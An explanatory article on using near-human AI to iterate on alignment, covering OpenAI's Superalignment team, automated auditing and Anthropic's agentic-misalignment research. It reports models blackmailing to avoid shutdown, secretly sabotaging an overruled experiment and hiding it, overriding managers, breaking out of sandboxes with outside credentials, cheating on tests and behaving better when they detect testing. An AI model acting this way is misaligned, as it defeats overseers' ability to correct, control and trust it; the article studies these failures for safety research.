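# Iterating with near-human-level AI as a route to alignment

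## What it means to iterate on alignment with near-human AI

Iterating on alignment with near-human AI is a proposed way of making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Developers would find and correct failures in AI systems about as capable as people, and put those systems to work on alignment research, before anyone builds systems far more capable than people. The proposal matters most if superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at practically every mental task) is coming, because people may have no way to correct such a system once it is running.

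Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment concerns what a system aims at, not how well it performs. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* illustrates this with two cases. An aligned AI might try to do what its user asks but be too stupid to succeed, or it might faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Misalignment in current models is often fairly mundane. A chatbot flatters a user who needed correcting (sycophancy), or a user gets it to give out instructions it should have withheld by using a trick prompt (a jailbreak).

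Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right on the first attempt. Suppose a prototype washing machine shakes itself across the floor at full spin. The engineers measure the speed at which the shaking starts, trace the problem to a spring that is too soft, fit a stiffer one and run the same load again. If the drum now knocks against the casing, they repeat the process. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) calls this kind of work on prototypes a huge part of how engineering research progresses, and hopes alignment can move in the same direction.

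For an AI model, the equivalent is the test-and-fix loop: find a failure, work out its cause, change the training and test again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe one turn of this loop in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. A researcher proposes a training method, runs the experiment, and then checks that the fix also works on cases unlike the training data and that it has not made the model worse at other things.

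The human range of a skill runs from a beginner's performance to the best human's, so "near-human" means little in this proposal unless it is clear which beginner and which best performer are meant. For chess, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the range at roughly 800 (a beginner) to 2800 (a world champion) on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. If the range started at a strong club player instead, it would be narrower, and an improving program would spend less time in it.

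An AI is at near-human level in a skill when it performs within or just above the human range, so that skilled people can still judge its work. The window is the period when this is true. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is well above near-human level. Cotra notes that it probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good.

### Near human at what?

No AI system is near human level at every task. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team devoted to this approach, made this point in Filan's July 2023 podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that language models at the time were vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, but significantly worse at arithmetic.

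Models' weaknesses have changed since then, but their abilities are still uneven. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI described its systems as doing research tasks "under human direction". OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. So a model can recall more than any person and still fall short of a competent researcher on a months-long project.

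Katja Grace argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time it has every human skill, it will be far better than people at many of them. There may never be a date on which AI as a whole is "human-level". Each skill has its own window near human level, and these windows open and close at different times, so a long window in one skill doesn't necessarily help with another.

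Leike pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time from everyone on his team, rather than replacing team members one by one, while people concentrated on the tasks that remained. To get a large gain, he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the few skills in which AI lags limit the gain, however superhuman it is in the others. If all tasks take about the same time and the rest of the work has to wait for the tasks people still do, output can rise at most a hundredfold when people do one task in a hundred, and at most a thousandfold when they do one in a thousand.

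### A subject, a workforce and a warning

*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Buck Shlegeris responded to it in 2025. He works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure they are aligned. Shlegeris objected that the argument leaves out a period of perhaps several years in which human-level systems exist and superintelligence does not. He thought this period would change the situation in at least three ways.

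Near-human systems would let researchers study when serious misalignment arises in a real and capable system, and try fixes on it, even crude ones. The systems could also do a great deal of research themselves, on alignment and other topics. Their existence would also be a public warning that machines may surpass people, and working beside a machine that does your job would make that prospect more vivid than reading about it.

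These uses have different requirements. A model that is useless as a researcher can still be a good research subject if it fails in the ways that stronger models will fail. A model used as a workforce has to be good at research, and honest enough that people can rely on what it reports. A model can serve as a warning without either property, but people outside the laboratories have to notice and have the power to respond. When somebody says that a period of near-human AI will help, it matters which use they have in mind, because the relevant skills differ and the length of the window may too.

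Shlegeris also mentioned a defensive use, in which people give human-level systems jobs they would not trust to a superintelligence. He expected some risk of misalignment from near-human systems too, but thought people could probably keep them under control.

### From a forecasting dispute to a company plan

The idea grew out of an argument about how quickly AI will pass through the human range of intelligence. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) described the view, which she went on to question, that AI will cross this range "in a blink". On this view, the brains of the slowest and sharpest humans are almost identical, so the human range must be a tiny part of all possible intelligence. Three days later, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov.

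If AI can take years to pass through the near-human range, researchers can use that time to work on alignment. In 2021 Cotra proposed practising on models that already had the potential to beat some people at a particular skill, so that serious failures would first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. In 2022 Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the least that is worth shipping. People might not be able to solve the whole problem themselves, but they could aim to build an AI just capable enough, and just aligned enough, to speed up research on aligning its successors.

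A year later this was OpenAI's official plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 5 July 2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The team was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and OpenAI would then run many copies of it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

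The reasoning began from a weakness in the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. It works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad, and OpenAI did not expect them to manage this with systems much smarter than themselves. The plan for the first automated researcher had three parts:

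1. Find a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, by having AI systems help with the judging. Alongside this, learn how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the methods catch them. This is a test of the inspectors: if they miss defects that somebody planted, they will miss others.

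Leike expected the first such researcher to work out how to align the next version of itself, rather than to align superintelligence directly. That next version would then bring more ability to aligning the one after it. In this plan, "iteration" means both that people repeatedly test and fix the models within a generation and that each model helps align its successor. If people miss a failure during testing, the flawed model goes on to do the research on aligning the next one.

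The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

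The team seems never to have received the promised computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it got nothing close to 20% and that the company's leadership routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said that OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of the total in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish experiments, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it did not last long enough to build the automated researcher. Its end is therefore poor evidence about whether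 the technical idea works, though it is better evidence about how a company under commercial pressure treats such a commitment.

More safety researchers, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, left OpenAI over the following months (Fortune, 2024), and some of them continued to pursue the idea elsewhere. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival developer. Kirchner co-authored a 2026 paper with Chen and colleagues that tasked AI agents with designing training methods against ten known alignment failures, each measurable with public benchmarks. That task is much narrower than the one OpenAI described in 2023, but the plan is recognisably the same. OpenAI's own target for 2028 is an automated researcher for AI in general, which could work on alignment or equally well on making the next model more powerful.

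### Four conditions

The washing machine engineers had several advantages. They had months to work, they could plainly see the shaking, and it did not stop when somebody came to watch. A spring that fixed the prototype would also fix the production model, and the manufacturer held back the launch until they had finished. Iterating on alignment with near-human AI depends on corresponding conditions, and each of them is open to doubt.

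Iterating on alignment requires AI to stay near human level, in the skills that matter, long enough for many rounds of work. Leike told Filan that the large training runs that produce a new model usually take a few months, so a year near human level might allow only a handful of generations.

Iteration requires that developers can see failures, but a capable model may be able to tell a test from normal use, so its failures may not show up in testing. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2023 announcement that its methods assumed models could not detect and undermine their own supervision during training, and that this assumption might break down.

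For iteration to work, fixes must carry over to stronger systems. MIRI argues that many problems of superintelligence do not naturally appear in weaker, safer systems, so developers would first face them on the "first critical try", the first use of an AI that could overpower people, after which nobody could correct a failed method.

Finally, developers must act on what they find, which means stopping for long enough to repair a fault when a competitor may not stop.

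Leike has been among the most hopeful that this can work, and told 80,000 Hours that the problem is one "we can actually iterate on". Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, takes the danger seriously but rejects the view that people are doomed if advanced AI comes soon. MIRI expects AI to be near human level only briefly and to help little with alignment during that time. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its foundation's board in September 2026, said in a statement that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Mint reported in *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*.

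## How the test-and-fix loop works on current models

Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot praises bad business plans. The researchers must first decide what counts as a failure, since the chatbot can encourage a nervous beginner without calling a bad plan brilliant. They write a few hundred plans, each with a flaw that a competent reader would catch, give them to the model and score its replies. Perhaps 40% of the replies don't mention the flaw.

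The researchers next look for the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have favoured compliments. To find out, the researchers can run an ablation, in which they train one copy of the model with the suspect ratings and one without, then compare the two. If the ratings are the cause, the researchers replace them and train again. They then repeat the test on new business plans, and also on bad poems and mistaken self-diagnoses, because the model may have learnt to be strict only about business plans. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining failures are mild enough to release the model.

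*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same procedure as standard practice for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. As an added precaution, when the researchers apply a fix to a full-scale training run, they watch for unexpected changes in behaviour as well as the intended improvement.

Each step depends on people who can follow the model's work. They need to know enough about bakeries to plant a fatal flaw in a plan and to tell whether a reply has found it. To trace the cause of a failure, they have to read the training data and understand what it teaches. They have to recognise a better answer when they write new training answers, and know which cases differ from the old ones when they choose new tests. To decide on release, they need to judge how much harm the remaining failures could do. If the plans were for fusion reactors and nobody on the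 team could tell a sound design from a dangerous one, the researchers could still carry out the steps and get a percentage, but they would not know what it measured.

Ideas about what to test come from several sources. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic drew on informal reports from people who had tried the model, monitoring of its use inside the company and a review of its training data. Other ideas come from real mishaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Researchers can also test remedies on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Evan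 Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values such models as a "testing ground for iteration".

### Auditor, target and judge

A research team cannot write and read many thousands of conversations by hand, so developers have models do much of it. In automated auditing, one model (the auditor) puts another (the target) into a test scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a third (the judge) reads the transcript and scores what the target did. Anthropic introduced its auditing agent in the Claude 4 system card in 2025 and ran it on another developer's models that summer. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives two example scenarios, one in which the target is a shopping assistant on the dark web and one in which it faces imminent shutdown unless humans come to harm.

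If the target model behaves well, an auditor can change its story and press harder, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to test models from six developers this way. They began with a guess about where an AI agent might do harm, wrote it up as a simulated workplace with colleagues, messages and files, and let the auditor run it. They read the transcripts themselves before treating anything as a finding. They also tried to work out whether the model had understood what it was doing, because a model that misses a harm needs a different remedy from one that sees the harm and goes ahead.

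The judge's output can be a score. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. If this is a plain average over transcripts, it could describe a model that is very slightly off (a score of 2) in 40% of conversations and perfect in the rest, or one that is perfect in 95% of conversations and atrocious (a score of 9) in the other 5%. The score also doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, since most users are not trying to provoke it.

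Alternatively, the judge can sort transcripts into categories, which gives a rate. Lynch and colleagues ran one fixed scenario 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, classify each transcript, for example as covert sabotage or compliance. They report 95% Wilson confidence intervals. When a model misbehaves in none of its *n* runs, the upper end of this interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96, so 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Two thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.2%. Lynch and colleagues say that their samples are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but not to rank models against one another.

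More runs would not remove every error. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios against particular models until something interesting happened, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it misbehave. Any audit has this problem, because auditors can report only the failures they manage to provoke.

The judge can be wrong as well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared results from two different auditors and found the same trends with both, and no sign that a model favoured itself. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake that both auditors make. The critique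 also points out that a judge can read only the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be all of it. The model under test may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The critique claims that Anthropic states some of its verdicts more confidently than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but thinks it is the best available measure of alignment.

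### The blackmail case from start to finish

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out a task. In one version of the best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional organisation, and its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that new leadership with different priorities plans to wipe it, and that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model's task is only to read the emails and reply appropriately.

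Researchers call this set-up a honeypot, because it gives the model a strong goal and an easy but unethical way to achieve it. Many models chose the unethical option. In a typical example that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model conceded that blackmail was ethically questionable, but argued that it could no longer serve American interests once it was gone, and decided to use the affair. Claude Opus 4, then among Anthropic's most capable models, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Models from other developers also resorted to blackmail.

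Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have changed the model's conduct as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial stage of training on a vast quantity of text.

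They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. This had worked while people mostly chatted with models, but in the blackmail scenario the model acted as an agent. When the researchers ran a reduced version of the safety training on a smaller model, its rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and then levelled off. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and acted as AIs tend to in science fiction. In further experiments, reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not undo earlier improvements, which was evidence against the other two possible causes.

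The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, ran a model through them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. They measured progress by the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), which was originally 22% for Sonnet 4. Training on the transcripts only reduced this to 15%, even though the situations in them were very similar to the tests.

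The researchers did much better when the examples included good reasons. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They then deleted these instructions from the training data so that the next model would learn to answer this way without them. In the resulting transcripts, the model discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

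A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn little except how to pass it. In that case, its developers can no longer rely on the test, and the model is not much safer. Anthropic saw something like this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on the artificial honeypots, its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

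Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the test. They chose conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by dodging somebody's oversight. The model has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to switch it off. Training on 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this material produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit.

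The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last stage of preparing this dataset, Claude compared each draft reply with the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the reply to fit. When the researchers left this stage out, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% back up to 19%. Similarly, when they selected honeypot transcripts using the model that normally scores answers during training, the results were even worse than with the simple filter. They believe this was because the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting. The loop therefore needs a person or system that can tell an excellent answer from a merely harmless one. Here people could write down the standard and check whether Claude was applying it sensibly.

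Leike's account of the fix that went into the products is brief. He says that Anthropic made three kinds of training material:

- data for supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- prompts for reinforcement learning, which give the model situations to practise in and earn rewards for its responses;
- synthetic data for reward modelling, which teaches the model that hands out those rewards what to favour.

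He reports that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

Opus 4.5's zero is more impressive than Sonnet 4.5's because Anthropic never trained Opus 4.5 on the near-copies. That suggests the model learnt something more general than how to pass one test. However, newer models' pretraining data may well include discussion of the blackmail study, which is a reason not to put too much weight on a long run of perfect scores. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by choosing models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the study.

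Lynch and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for new failures in models from late 2025 and 2026. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. None of the five Claude models in that comparison interfered secretly. But Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on blackmail, blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs and told the team about it, and Opus 4.6 did the same in 13. I'd much rather have an agent that admits this than one that hides it, but it is still overruling its managers.

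### Scores from Claude 4 to Opus 5.5

The broader audit covers many behaviours besides blackmail, across thousands of simulated scenarios. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when several companies' new reasoning models were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and early versions of Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. He says the models' behaviour improved within six months. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on the audit than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still. He rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a par with Opus 4.5.

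Progress since then has been less even, as the 2026 system cards show. The June card, *Claude Fable 5*, places Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then got the best score in July, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported a new best score.

| Claude model | Release | Result on Anthropic's audit |
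|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Much better than Opus 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Better than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Best up to that date |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
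| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Best up to that date |

Anthropic keeps changing the audit, so scores from different system cards may not be comparable. For Opus 5.5, it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests.

In a narrower test, Anthropic put several recent models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. The rate fell steeply in a few months, although Mythos 5.2 was also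 more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test.

Anthropic's overall estimate of the danger has meanwhile risen. In July it rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". In September its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave a rating of "low", in line with a risk report from August. A model can score better on an audit and still be rated riskier, because the risk also depends on how much people rely on the model, what it has access to and how well it could hide its actions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues more generally that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

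Anthropic produced most of these results, including all the audit rankings in the table. It ran most of its Opus 5 tests in-house, though the UK AI Security Institute did some of the alignment testing. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, which no outside group could have done, and found that the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

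Anthropic named METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, among its outside testers for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR says its summary does not assess the model's alignment, so its involvement does not confirm the audit score. METR was not paid and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

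### Alignment "on easy mode"

People have already handed parts of this work to AI. Leike says Claude now does most of his team's transcript reading. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says AI has arguably passed the level at which people can supervise it reliably and at scale. On this view, alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models, which works only as long as the monitors are not scheming (hiding misaligned aims from their overseers to pursue them later).

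Still, when a judge flags a transcript today, a researcher can open it and see what went wrong. Nobody needs special expertise to understand that threatening to expose Kyle's affair is blackmail. Leike says this is why developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". They rely on being able to read and understand what their models produce when they make training data, study transcripts and measure progress. Once models do things that people cannot follow, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

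## How long AI took to cross the human range in games and image recognition

The length of the window in a skill depends on how wide the human range is and how fast AI moves through it. If both are on the same scale, you can divide one by the other:

*window length = width of the human range ÷ speed of AI progress*

Chess is the easiest case to measure, because people and programs both have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the best human at 2882, the rating Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The range is therefore 2,082 points wide. Programs took about 49 years to cross it, from 1957 to 2006, gaining about 42 points a year on average. A player with a 42-point lead should score about 56% against the other. At that pace, each year's best program would be only slightly better than the last, and someone who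 wanted to study a program of about their own strength would have years to do it.

The rate of 42 points a year is the width of the range divided by the 49 years it took to cross, so it is not extra evidence for the 49 years. The formula is more useful for estimating how long the crossing would take with a different range or speed. At 42 points a year, a program would need about 33 years to go from an average player (1500) to the best human, and about 16 years from a professional (2200). If programs had improved ten times as fast, they would have crossed the full range in about five years.

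These calculations assume steady progress, and real progress may be uneven. But averaged over many years, chess programs seem to have improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. AI Impacts gives a rating of 3558 for the best program in July 2020, which is 656 points above the best program in 2006, a gain of about 47 points a year. Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score about 2% against the 2020 program.

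### Where each range begins and ends

AI Impacts, a research group for which Grace writes, has made similar estimates for several other skills.

| Skill | Start point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program reaches about 800 Elo | 2006: a program reaches 2902 Elo, above any human | About 49 |
| Go | By 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
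| English draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel shows his program on television | 1994: Chinook wins the world title | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: bots can beat people who have just learned the game | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 21 (the dates are 20 apart) |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012: a program beats a typical untrained person | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |
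| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: a program performs just below eye specialists | 2016: a program matches eye specialists | "Around ten" (the dates are 20 apart) |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The start date for chess comes from a graph in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date partly because it preferred to err towards a narrow human range. For the end date, it used 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, still the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. It did not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because a player can win a match without being stronger overall. If that match is the end point, the crossing took 40 years.

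The early records for Go are worse. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by the editors of a Go wiki. Early programs did not play in tournaments, so nobody rated them, and they may have passed beginners well before 1987. The end date is more certain. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had faced Ke Jie. Grace points out that if the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half. The older version probably could, since it had just beaten him in a three-game match.

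AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes its start date from a television demonstration of Samuel's program. The paper has no rating for the program, only reports that it could easily beat novices and that the demonstration pleased IBM's shareholders. The program was definitely past beginner level by 1962, when it beat a man who would win the Connecticut state championship four years later. The end date is also unclear, because Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and won the title when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook was close to the best human but had not shown that it was better. AI Impacts also found contradictions in the histories it used and calls the data somewhat unreliable. Even on its most cautious start date, the crossing took more than 33 years.

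The StarCraft estimate compares two different games. The bots of 1998 played the original, and AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, played its sequel, StarCraft II. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) bases the start date on private discussions with people who write bots. He leaves out the game's built-in computer opponent because it can always see what the other player is doing. AlphaStar beat MaNa, who was about 13th in that year's main competition, so the end point is a strong professional and not the best player. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thinks this is mostly correct. If so, AlphaStar may have beaten professionals before it could match their strategy, and AI may still have been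 within the human range at strategy after 2018.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images. In the contest based on it, a program gets five guesses at each image's category and scores a point if any is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) estimates untrained human performance from a test of five people, made up of the researchers and a few friends. They had no time limit, so their results depended on their patience. They got between 11% and 26% of the images wrong, with a median of 19%. For trained performance, the report uses the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories, who got 5.1% wrong. Few people label images as a hobby, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice. Programs passed the untrained median in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and the trained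 annotator in 2015, with 4.5%.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares doctors and programs on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. Fourteen ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first algorithm, in 1996, achieved 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it caught more disease than the average ophthalmologist but raised more false alarms. In late 2016, Google's algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with the eight ophthalmologists it was compared with. Johnson says programs took around ten years to get from just below expert level to expert level, but these two algorithms' results are 20 years apart.

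The diabetic retinopathy case includes no beginner, so it covers only the top of the human range. The end date is also doubtful for a typical program's performance in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images from US veterans. The systems' sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

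Correcting the weak records would probably not reduce the estimated crossing times for chess, Go or draughts from decades to months. An error of five years makes little difference to a crossing that took 49 years. Errors in the dates matter far more for ImageNet, where moving the start by one year changes the estimate by a third.

A bigger problem is that many of the cases are games, which have clear rules and quick results. AI Impacts acknowledges that board games may be unusual, and notes that robots still struggled to handle everyday objects. Grace knew of fewer clear cases in which AI crossed the human range in years instead of decades, and said the most obvious ones were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. The speed also depends on how many people work on a problem and how much computing power they have. A well-funded industry might make in a few years the kind of progress that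 took chess programmers half a century.

### A narrower range gives a shorter window

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the best human, but they crossed most of the professional range in about six months. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Measured to the match with Ke Jie instead, the crossing took 20 months.

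Part of that jump may have come from DeepMind suddenly putting far more effort into Go than anyone had before. Effort is harder to increase that quickly in a field where companies already spend heavily. Still, the contrast shows how much the width of the human range depends on who counts as a beginner. Somebody who has never played Go is bad at it mainly through lack of practice. Comparing only people who have trained hard removes most of that difference and leaves a much narrower range.

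AI Impacts estimates that programs took two or three years to get from the lower end of *Jeopardy!* champions to beating the best, which IBM's Watson did in 2011. It guesses that going from beginner level to beating the best would have taken at least a decade.

The length of the crossing also depends on where the top of the human range is set. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts' question, gives 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, from a program that played "better than average" in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But a program can match the best humans without being unbeatable. Polaris, an earlier program built in 2007, was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically significant margin. With that as the end point, the crossing took about a decade.

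For ImageNet, the same project treats the annotator's 5.1% error rate as average human performance, about twice that rate as beginner level, and half of it as superhuman. By these definitions, AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 2013 to 2017. AI Impacts' figure of three years is similar but covers a different range of performance, ending in 2015 at the level that *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls average.

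The relevant range depends on what people want to do with the AI. A program that plays chess like a child may be no use to somebody who wants to learn how strong programs fail. If researchers need an AI at least as good as a trained professional before its failures are informative or its work is useful, the range should start there. That would leave about 16 of the 49 years for chess, assuming steady progress, and less than two of the 30 or more years for Go.

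### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people overestimate how wide the human range of intelligence is because they deal socially only with other people. Their everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and the rest reserved for minds far beyond any human.

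On this longer scale, Yudkowsky wrote, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein might differ only by minor genetic tweaks. The distance to a chimpanzee's brain is much greater. A chimp could not tell the two men apart, and Yudkowsky thought that humanity's descendants might not see much difference either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right.

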